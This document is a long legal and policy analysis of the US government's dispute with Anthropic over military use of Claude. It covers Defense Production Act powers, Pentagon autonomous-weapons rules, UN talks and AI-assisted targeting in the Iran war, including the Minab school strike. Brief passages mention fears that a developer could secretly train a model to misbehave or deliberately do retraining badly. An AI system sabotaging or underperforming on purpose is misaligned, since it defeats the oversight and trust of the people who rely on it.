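Some people read the act broadly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) urged President Trump to use it to resolve the copyright cases against AI companies, a use far removed from military procurement. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim took a narrower view in response to Hegseth's threat, saying in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the act to mobilise industry in emergencies. Their view has some political weight because their committee handles the act in the Senate, but a court would start with the act's broad wording.

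### Training a new version

To get past Claude's own refusals, the Pentagon would need a version trained to refuse less. The case for forcing the company to supply one is the weakest of the three.

A retrained model looks like a new product, and the act may not let the government order one. Baker notes that some agencies, including FEMA, think they can order products a company doesn't ordinarily make, but he argues that if Congress had meant to allow this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court has become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague statutes, and cites its ruling against most of the president's emergency tariffs. The government's best reply is that the act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which could describe training a model.

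Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), three lawyers at Jones Walker, called the threat to redesign Claude's safeguards probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in US history. They found it ironic because the administration had promised to free AI companies from regulation.

A court order would also be hard to carry out. Title I does not cover employment contracts, so the government could use the act to direct Anthropic but not to make its researchers stay, and many of them might resign. Officials would have trouble telling whether the company had done the work badly on purpose, because a model can perform poorly for innocent reasons.

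#### Apple and the FBI

The nearest precedent is a dispute that no higher court resolved. In December 2015, a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of the killers had used. The phone may have been set to erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection so that the FBI could try every possible passcode.

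Apple refused, arguing that the order would force it to write code it considered dangerous. It estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders to support their existing powers. In a separate iPhone case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge rejected this use of the Act and said the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer".

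The day before the hearing in California, the government told the court that someone else might be able to unlock the phone. A week later the phone was unlocked, and the government dropped the case. So the courts never decided whether the government can make a company weaken its product.

The government would have a stronger legal basis against Anthropic than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act expressly lets the president compel production. But training a new Claude would take far more work than the few weeks of programming the government wanted from Apple. Other developers were also willing to sell the Pentagon a model, so a judge might ask why it needed to force Anthropic to supply one.

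### If the act is not enough

If a court held that the act did not cover an order, the president might claim that he could issue it anyway as commander in chief. President Truman made a similar claim in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened production.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, holding that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in an opinion that later courts have often followed, that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he goes against its wishes. The government would therefore have a fairly strong case for a rated order, but a weak one for requiring Claude to be retrained without clear support in a statute,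 even in wartime.

The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, which Truman chose not to use because his lawyers thought the process too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government therefore can't rely on the act to seize a copy of a model's weights. If it ordered Anthropic to "supply" the weights permanently, the company could argue that the order was in effect a requisition.

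The Fifth Amendment would also require the government to pay for any private property it took, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets, which would probably include a model's weights, can count as property. This might not stop an order, because an owner usually gets the money afterwards, and under a rated order the government already pays the ordinary price. The amount would be hard to settle for an unrestricted licence, because Anthropic has never sold one. The company might care most about losing customers who trusted its limits on use, but courts don't usually compensate for such indirect losses.

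### Whether training a model is speech

The First Amendment generally stops the government from making people express views they reject. Anthropic could argue that it expresses its values when it trains Claude on its constitution. Ordering the company to remove those values would then resemble ordering a newspaper to change its editorials.

The courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects how a company trains its model, a question Rozenshtein calls "genuinely unsettled". In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a social media company can be exercising protected editorial judgment when it selects and arranges posts, but several justices questioned how far this protection reached when an algorithm made the choices. A developer decides how a model should behave in general, but can't predict most of what it will write.

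Anthropic's argument would be weaker for Claude Gov, which the published constitution does not cover. On a classified network, few people would mistake the model's answers for the company's opinions. A 2006 Supreme Court case would also help the government. Law schools wanted to exclude military recruiters in protest at the military's ban on openly gay service members, and Congress cut off federal money to universities that excluded them. The Court upheld the law because it regulated what the schools did and left them free to criticise the policy. An order to supply Claude without the red lines looks similar, since Anthropic could still publicly oppose the Pentagon's uses. An order to retrain the model is harder to compare, because Anthropic's staff would have to create something that goes against the company's values.

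Anthropic would have a simpler constitutional argument if officials issued the order to punish it for criticising them. It would not have to prove that training is speech, because it could bring the same retaliation claim that succeeded in the District Court in August.

### The threat and the alternative

No court had to decide these questions, because three days after the meeting the administration "had apparently dropped the DPA threat", in Lawfare's words, and announced the designation instead.

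If Hegseth had gone ahead, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. The criminal penalties make open defiance risky even for a company that expects to win in court. They also make the threat of an order useful to officials who may never issue one. Baker has written that the possibility of an order can be "sufficient leverage" in negotiations. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported in October that Michael had promised to use a range of executive powers, including export limits, against uncooperative AI companies.

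The government had used the act on AI before, in a milder way. Under President Biden, it required developers to report their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). That order, since withdrawn, relied on a power to gather information, but some Republicans still called it overreach. The order makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that the act doesn't apply to AI at all, but it is a poor precedent for making a company change its product. Experts told AP during the dispute that Hegseth's proposed use of the act was unprecedented.

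#### Essential and dangerous at once

In the District Court's view, the threat to use the act weakened Hegseth's case, because an order under it would have meant that Anthropic was "essential to national security rather than a threat to it".

A customer can need a supplier and still have good reason to distrust it, and the need makes the distrust more serious. For years the US military launched satellites on rockets with Russian-made engines because it had no ready replacement, while Congress pushed it to end that dependence.

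However, the Pentagon specifically feared that Anthropic might secretly train Claude to misbehave. Ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude would have given it an opportunity to do so, and a new grievance. An order that only removed the usage policy fits that fear better, because the Pentagon could have kept using a version it had already tested. Even so, the threat makes more sense as pressure on a company whose product the Pentagon wanted and whose terms it disliked.

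### China's duty to assist

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Intelligence agencies may ask companies for the help they need, and can have people detained for obstructing them. Other laws require network operators to give the security agencies technical support, and companies to cooperate when those agencies need data. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian resources, with compensation for their owners.

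Chinese officials have said that the intelligence law does not require companies to spy abroad, and the law requires only help given "in accordance with law". Companies cannot easily rely on that limit, because Chinese courts do not accept lawsuits over acts of state in national defence. Anthropic, by contrast, could make American officials explain their actions to a judge.

China also regulates training directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment before release. The Chinese government therefore already dictates the values of consumer chatbots, while it is unsettled whether the US government can dictate a model's values even for military use.

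There is little public evidence that China has used its intelligence or mobilisation laws to force an AI developer to hand over or change a model. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The state may rarely need to force developers to cooperate, because refusing an official request is dangerous for a Chinese company, and many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so the military can download them.

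### Emergency powers in France and Britain

France has a closer equivalent of the American act. Under a 2023 defence law, the government can requisition people, goods and services when the country faces a serious threat, and must pay for what it takes. It can also make defence contractors put its orders ahead of other customers'. The power to requisition services might cover an AI company's work, but France has not publicly used it that way. Its armed forces got access to models from Mistral, the leading French developer, through an ordinary agreement announced in January 2026.

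Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, which can allow property to be taken with or without compensation. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. The government didn't use this power even during the coronavirus pandemic.

A more practical British power comes from surveillance law. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can secretly order a communications company to maintain the technical ability to give the authorities access to data. It is unclear whether this power could apply to an AI developer, and the public might not find out if it were used on one, because companies are not allowed to disclose such orders. According to press reports in February 2025, Britain had used the power to demand access to data that Apple's customers had encrypted in its cloud. Apple then stopped offering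 its strongest cloud encryption to British users rather than build a way around it. A foreign AI developer could similarly withdraw a model from Britain, but Anthropic, as an American company, could not easily escape an American order.

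## Rules that require human judgment over force

Michael argued during the dispute that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the autonomous weapons Anthropic was worried about. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets conditions for developing and using such weapons and names the officials who must approve them. It doesn't ban the weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

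### Which systems the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone switches it on, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. Weapons that an operator can watch and stop also count, as long as the attack would go ahead if the operator did nothing.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. It can do most other tasks itself, including finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator and timing the shot. The operator may select a specific group of targets, such as a formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type, such as a model of tank. An operator who sends a missile after five tanks on a screen is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who sends a drone to hunt for any tank of a certain model in a valley is using an autonomous one.

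The directive does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, mines or anything that isn't a weapon system. It therefore leaves out much of the military work that Amodei has described Claude doing, such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. In that work Claude is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks options for a person who decides. If Claude ranks 50 buildings for an officer planning an air strike, the officer chooses and a crew carries out the attack. The directive doesn't require anyone to review Claude, even if the officer follows its ranking every time. If the software sent its first choice straight to a weapon that fired without waiting for the officer, the combination would be an autonomous weapon system.

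The cyber exclusion matters too, because Amodei listed cyber operations among Claude's uses. A model that shut down an enemy's power grid on its own initiative could endanger hospitals without coming under the directive. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the 2023 version also does not bind other government bodies such as the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that the US has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

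### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It never defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify the ambiguous 2012 text. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the Pentagon had left the phrase unchanged and that American diplomats had made it a central part of their position at the United Nations.

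Those diplomats explained the phrase in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. They wrote that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that it concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not have to include manual control. On this reading, a commander who knows how a drone behaves, studies the area and decides to launch it may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody picks the individual targets or can call the drone back.

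The vagueness has a sensible reason. A ship's crew facing dozens of incoming missiles has seconds to respond and can tell fairly easily what they are. A strike in a crowded city carries a much greater risk of a terrible mistake, but usually allows more time to think. A fixed rule suited to the city could leave the crew too little time to defend the ship. But a flexible rule is hard to enforce, because the Pentagon decides how much human judgment is appropriate for weapons it wants.

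The rest of the directive makes the phrase more specific. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, with clear steps for turning functions off. The armed services must test each system against opponents who adapt to it, and certify that operators have been properly trained. These requirements limit accidents more than autonomy. An unreliable system ought to fail them, but a weapon that reliably attacks the intended kind of target could pass without anyone approving its choices.

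### Who has to approve a weapon

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they are put into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

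Michael negotiated with Anthropic and, because he holds the research post, also has to approve new autonomous weapons before development. Hegseth gave another reviewer, the acquisition under secretary, the job of putting "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The review takes place entirely inside the Pentagon, and both officials were also responsible for getting AI to the forces without suppliers' limits, though that doesn't make either of them a careless reviewer.

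The reviewers first check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and comes with a testing plan. Before the weapon is fielded, they check that tests have confirmed this and that operators have suitable training. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

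A general-purpose model would have trouble meeting some of these conditions. The directive incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within them. The principles also call for staff to understand how the system was developed and how it works, but the government's lawyers described Claude and its competitors as black boxes. The reviewers must see evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Anthropic can correct Claude Gov's training only by supplying a new model, so the Pentagon would probably need the developer's help to meet that condition. If the replacement behaved very differently, the weapon could need another senior review, which would be awkward for a department that wants new models in service within 30 days.

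The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles or staffed installations by attacking incoming objects, such as missiles, when the attack is very fast or very large;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles from objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming.

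The second exemption covers cases much like the ones Michael put to Anthropic. A laser that shoots down drones over a base could qualify if an operator is watching it and can stop it. A shield that protects cities from hypersonic missiles qualifies less clearly, because the exemption is for local defence, but the officials could still approve it. Exempt weapons still have to allow for appropriate human judgment and go through ordinary testing and legal checks. The Pentagon had already distinguished weapons that shoot at objects in defence from weapons that target people, which Anthropic's ban apparently did not do. Anthropic could have copied much of the Pentagon's list into its contract.

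The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't specify how urgent the need must be or when a waiver expires.

### A policy the Pentagon can rewrite

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, approved the directive in January 2023. One of her successors could replace it without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the defense committees within 30 days of a change, so Congress would find out only afterward. The directive gives orders to the Pentagon's own staff, and a supplier or a member of the public generally can't go to court to enforce it.

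The 2023 text still appeared to be in force last summer. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), in the July/August issue of the Arms Control Association's magazine, treats it as current policy. But the Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth set up in January could probably waive the senior reviews, because no statute requires them.

Michael was only partly right. If an autonomous weapon requires senior review, the directive forbids a unit to field it unless senior officials have approved it or the review has been waived. Anthropic wanted a term that would rule out using Claude in such a weapon even after approval, and nothing in the directive does that.

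### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of this policy into law. On June 10 it finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. The draft would require the directive's review process by law. It would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and in it the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology.

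The draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is slightly stricter than the directive's central rule, which requires designers to make such judgment possible. "Appropriate" remains undefined, but according to the Arms Control Association, the committee tried to spell out what it involves. A human operator must be able to supervise the system and intervene or end its operation. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and operators must get enough data to monitor it.

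The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. After a strike on the wrong building, an investigator could then check whether the system had old information or misread good information. Keeping these records would be simpler for a conventional program than for a language model. Engineers can log all of a model's inputs and outputs, but its written explanation of a choice may not match the process that produced the choice.

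Another section would set up an incident repository to collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Civil aviation has become safer partly by studying near misses, which militaries have more reason than airlines to keep quiet. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work as expected under realistic conditions, but it may struggle because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

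Because the sections deal with military AI as well as autonomous weapons, they might apply to some of the decision-support systems that the directive leaves out. The number would depend on the definitions.

#### Rival bills

Most of this text came from a bill that senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on June 8. The Republican majority accepted it into the draft within two days, along with large parts of a bill from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had their own proposals, and Kirsten Gillibrand had one about nuclear weapons. The committee's version was less specific about protecting Americans from surveillance than the other Democratic bills were. The Senate was therefore closer to agreement on Anthropic's weapons red line than on its surveillance red line.

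The House Armed Services Committee approved its own defence bill on June 4 after heated arguments about the Iran war and other subjects, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed a version, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's draft. That month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called on lawmakers to include robust limits in the final act.

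On December 8, Mike Rogers, the House committee's chairman, put forward the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which combines the defence bill with several others, on subjects from intelligence to forests. Its titles on procurement and research contain sections on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and the leadership of the testing office. No section heading in those two titles mentions human judgment over force, an incident repository, or the limits a supplier may place on its model. Congress often puts rules about Pentagon policy in a later title, so the absence of these topics from the headings doesn't mean that the negotiators rejected them.

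If the committee's requirements became law, they would narrow the existing any-lawful-use clauses without renegotiation. They would also give the human-control term in OpenAI's contract a basis in law that the Pentagon's board could not waive. They would not give suppliers the right to add their own limits. Anthropic's red line would still be stricter, because the draft accepts lethal autonomous weapons as long as people supervise them.

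### Nuclear launch

The committee's draft contains one absolute ban, on using AI or autonomous systems for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed this ban in 2023.

The Pentagon had already promised, in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is wider than the Senate ban because it covers informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. But it is easier to undo than a statute because a later administration can drop it without going through Congress.

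The difference between informing a decision and making it matters because a president might have only minutes to respond to a warning. If an AI system wrongly reported an incoming attack and recommended targets, this would still satisfy the ban because the president would make the decision. Gillibrand's bill would have closed part of this gap by prohibiting AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee left that provision out.

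### What the laws of war require

The laws of war apply whether or not a country has special rules on autonomy. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Those who plan an attack must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify the target. The fullest statement of these rules is a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The US has not ratified it but accepts that many of its rules are binding as customary law.

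The Pentagon's position, set out in its law of war manual, is that the law requires the person using a weapon to make legal judgments, not the weapon itself. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon therefore has to judge in advance that its attacks will be lawful. This may be easy in a stretch of sea with only enemy warships on it, but in a town the commander would have to predict what the weapon will encounter and how it will react.

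The 1977 treaty also requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If a school bus pulls up next to a radar after the launch, an operator with a video link might notice it and stop the attack. If nobody is watching, it is unclear who the bus could "become apparent" to. Some governments conclude that commanders must not use an unwatched weapon where buses might appear, and that existing law already deals with the problem. Others want a treaty that specifies when a person must be watching. Existing law does apply, as the first group says, but it leaves each military to decide how much supervision is enough.

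### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 parties and five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

A Group of Governmental Experts does most of the drafting. Its mandate from 2023 was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed text, binding or not. The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This definition is close to the Pentagon's. Both are about weapons, and the draft's would not naturally cover software that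 only ranks targets for an officer.

The experts described the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. It combines the American term "judgment" with "control", which many other governments prefer. "Context-appropriate" is nearly as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in the Pentagon's directive. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that the group adopted its final report on September 4.

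#### The November conference

The convention's members met for a week in November 2026 to decide what to do with this work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports broad support, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one.

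Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern AI weapons, while the US preferred voluntary norms. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed on the last night of talks. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account is unusually detailed. At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

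The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could take a more negative view. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its disappointment seems justified, because the change is small. The experts had been formulating elements of an instrument by consensus since 2023. They will now elaborate the instrument itself, still by consensus, so Russia and the US can each veto the result.

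#### Votes in the General Assembly

Support for new rules is easier to see in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. The US voted for both. In November 2025, the assembly's disarmament committee approved the next resolution by 156 votes to 5, with the US and Russia among those against.

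These resolutions don't bind anyone, but the assembly could open treaty talks outside the convention. A majority of countries did this for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear powers has joined. An autonomous weapons treaty made the same way could set a standard and put pressure on suppliers in the countries that joined. It would not bind the Pentagon unless the US joined it.

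### What Washington and Beijing said

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have made a few statements to each other about human control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026.

The two governments described the meeting differently. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

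Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, "involved" is a low standard. A general who approves a plan in the morning is involved in every attack the machines carry out that afternoon. China has used the stricter-sounding idea of "human control" narrowly before. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it described the weapons of concern as ones that work without any human control for the whole of a task and that nobody can stop once they have started. A weapon with an off switch would not fit that description. The Shenzhen statements may help officials begin more detailed talks, but neither army could use them to decide whether a particular weapon was acceptable.

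### What each phrase asks of a commander

Much of this argument depends on a few phrases that politicians use almost interchangeably. Suppose a commander wants drones to destroy enemy radars in a valley over the next hour.

| Phrase | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Assign someone to approve or reject each target | The drone waits for approval before it strikes |
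| Human on the loop | Assign someone to watch, with a working means of stopping the drones | The drone strikes unless that person stops it |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Know how the drones behave and decide whether, when and where to use them | Depends on the weapon and the situation, and may be nothing |
| Meaningful human control | Understand the drones and the valley, and limit the targets, area and time | Usually supervise, and be able to step in |

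Drones with a person in the loop need a radio link that the enemy can't jam, and they stop attacking if they lose it. The Pentagon's directive does not use the phrase "in the loop", but its category of semi-autonomous weapons is close, since an operator selects the targets. The match isn't exact, because the operator can select a group of targets and leave the weapon to attack those in it.

With a person on the loop, the weapon strikes unless that person stops it. This corresponds to the directive's "operator-supervised autonomous weapon." This arrangement is faster, and one operator can oversee many drones, but the operator has to notice a mistake and react before the strike. If 20 drones find radars in the same minute, the operator has about three seconds for each.

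Campaigners for a treaty introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the ICRC still calls for such control. The term has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally want the person in charge to understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what the weapon will do, and to limit its targets, area and running time accordingly. According to Reaching Critical Will, one delegation at the experts' meetings wanted to ban unpredictable systems and any system that didn't allow such control. In the valley, the commander might have to confirm that no civilians live near the radars, and to switch the drones off after the hour even if some radars survived.

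"Meaningful human control" is in some respects the most demanding phrase, but it does not always require a person to approve each target. A drone confined to an empty valley for an hour might satisfy it with nobody in the loop. A person who approves 100 targets an hour from a list, with no time to check any of them, is in the loop but has very little meaningful control.

The phrases also make the Pentagon's assurance to Anthropic easier to interpret. Parnell said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. All four arrangements in the table involve a human somewhere, so his statement could be true even while the Pentagon developed weapons that choose their own targets. Anthropic similarly defined its red line as warfare with no person involved, which left unclear whether having a person launch the drones counted as enough involvement. A contract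 that specified who must approve what, and when, would have given both sides requirements they could check.

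## What human review achieves in practice

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

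The Pentagon does not classify a weapon as autonomous if a person makes the decision. But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### How a building becomes a target

US targeting starts with a commander's aim, such as stopping an enemy navy from closing a strait. Intelligence staff look for places whose loss would serve that aim and build a file on each, with its location, its use and the evidence for both. Other staff check the evidence and compare the site with a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Lawyers consider whether an attack would be lawful, and planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A commander then approves the strike, a crew carries it out, and analysts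 assess the damage.

The commander gives approval near the end of the process and relies on everyone who worked on the file. If the file describes a building as a naval headquarters, the commander can ask how recent the evidence is but can rarely check the building.

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, puts much of this work into one program. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

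Maven also reduces the number of people involved. In her 2024 study *Building the Tech Coalition*, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use it to do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

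A language model can search thousands of reports for mentions of a building, summarise them and draft part of the file. Air Force Times described Claude as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who receives such a draft has to find the flaw in an argument that already reads well, which is hard. The model also has only the records to work from, so if they are ten years out of date, its summary will be too.

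### What Claude did in Iran

Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) recounts that Central Command kept using Claude after Trump's order because the model was too deeply built into its classified systems to remove quickly.

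Reports disagree about Claude's role in choosing targets. The Decoder wrote that Claude, running inside Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that Claude did not draw up lists of targets, though the source had a reason to play down its role. Both accounts could be partly right. If other software in Maven picked out a site and Claude then summarised the evidence and ranked the site, people could disagree about whether the resulting list was Claude's.

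Court filings in June revealed that the military had also used a government version of xAI's Grok within Maven during the war. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said the system had supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Because the military used more than one language model, even proof that one had handled a particular file would not show that it was Claude.

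### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade earlier. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and put the total at between 157 and 168.

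The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Cooper told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. In June Trump said that "mistakes are made", but that he did not think the US had done it. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had carried out the attack. It concluded that the US had not done "everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). According to Just Security, the Guard's naval buildings on the same block were a lawful target, so the legal dispute is about the school building.

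The strike probably happened because Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to preliminary findings that the New York Times reported in March. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who developed the target did not know. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, blamed a missed note and systems that did not share information. The no-strike list was also out of date. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, said that Hegseth's cuts to the office had stopped its work on updating the list.

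It is not known whether AI played any part in the mistaken US strike on the Minab school in Iran. According to Futurism's account of the New York Times report, the military was investigating whether an AI model or other data software had caused the mistake, but officials called it "human error" either way. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that the military may not have used Maven's Claude-powered tools for this attack. Semafor's sources blamed people, while O'Connor cites other reports that attributed the mistake to over-reliance on AI. KEYT reported that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the findings in April and that Central Command was still holding it in July. The Pentagon had not released the findings by late November.

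Another reviewer might not have saved the school. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target, Semafor reported. To notice the changes, someone had to compare recent images with older ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

Lawfare argued that the problem lay with the Defense Department, not with the use of AI in targeting. It cited a 2021 US strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified them. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the bad intelligence, but argues that it turned that intelligence into a strike faster and left fewer chances to check it. This is plausible for the campaign as a whole but less certain for Minab,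 because militaries usually prepare targets for the first day of a planned war well in advance. If planners had weeks to check this file, the missing note explains the strike better than Maven's speed does.

Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike. This is believable, since Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude on a classified network. He also said that if Claude had been used, the use would not have crossed the company's red lines. He was right, because the relevant red line banned warfare with no person involved, and officers had produced the coordinates for this strike. The red line would therefore not have protected the school even if the Pentagon had accepted it and followed it perfectly. It required a person to make the decision, and at Minab the people who made it apparently did not know they were aiming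 at a school.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

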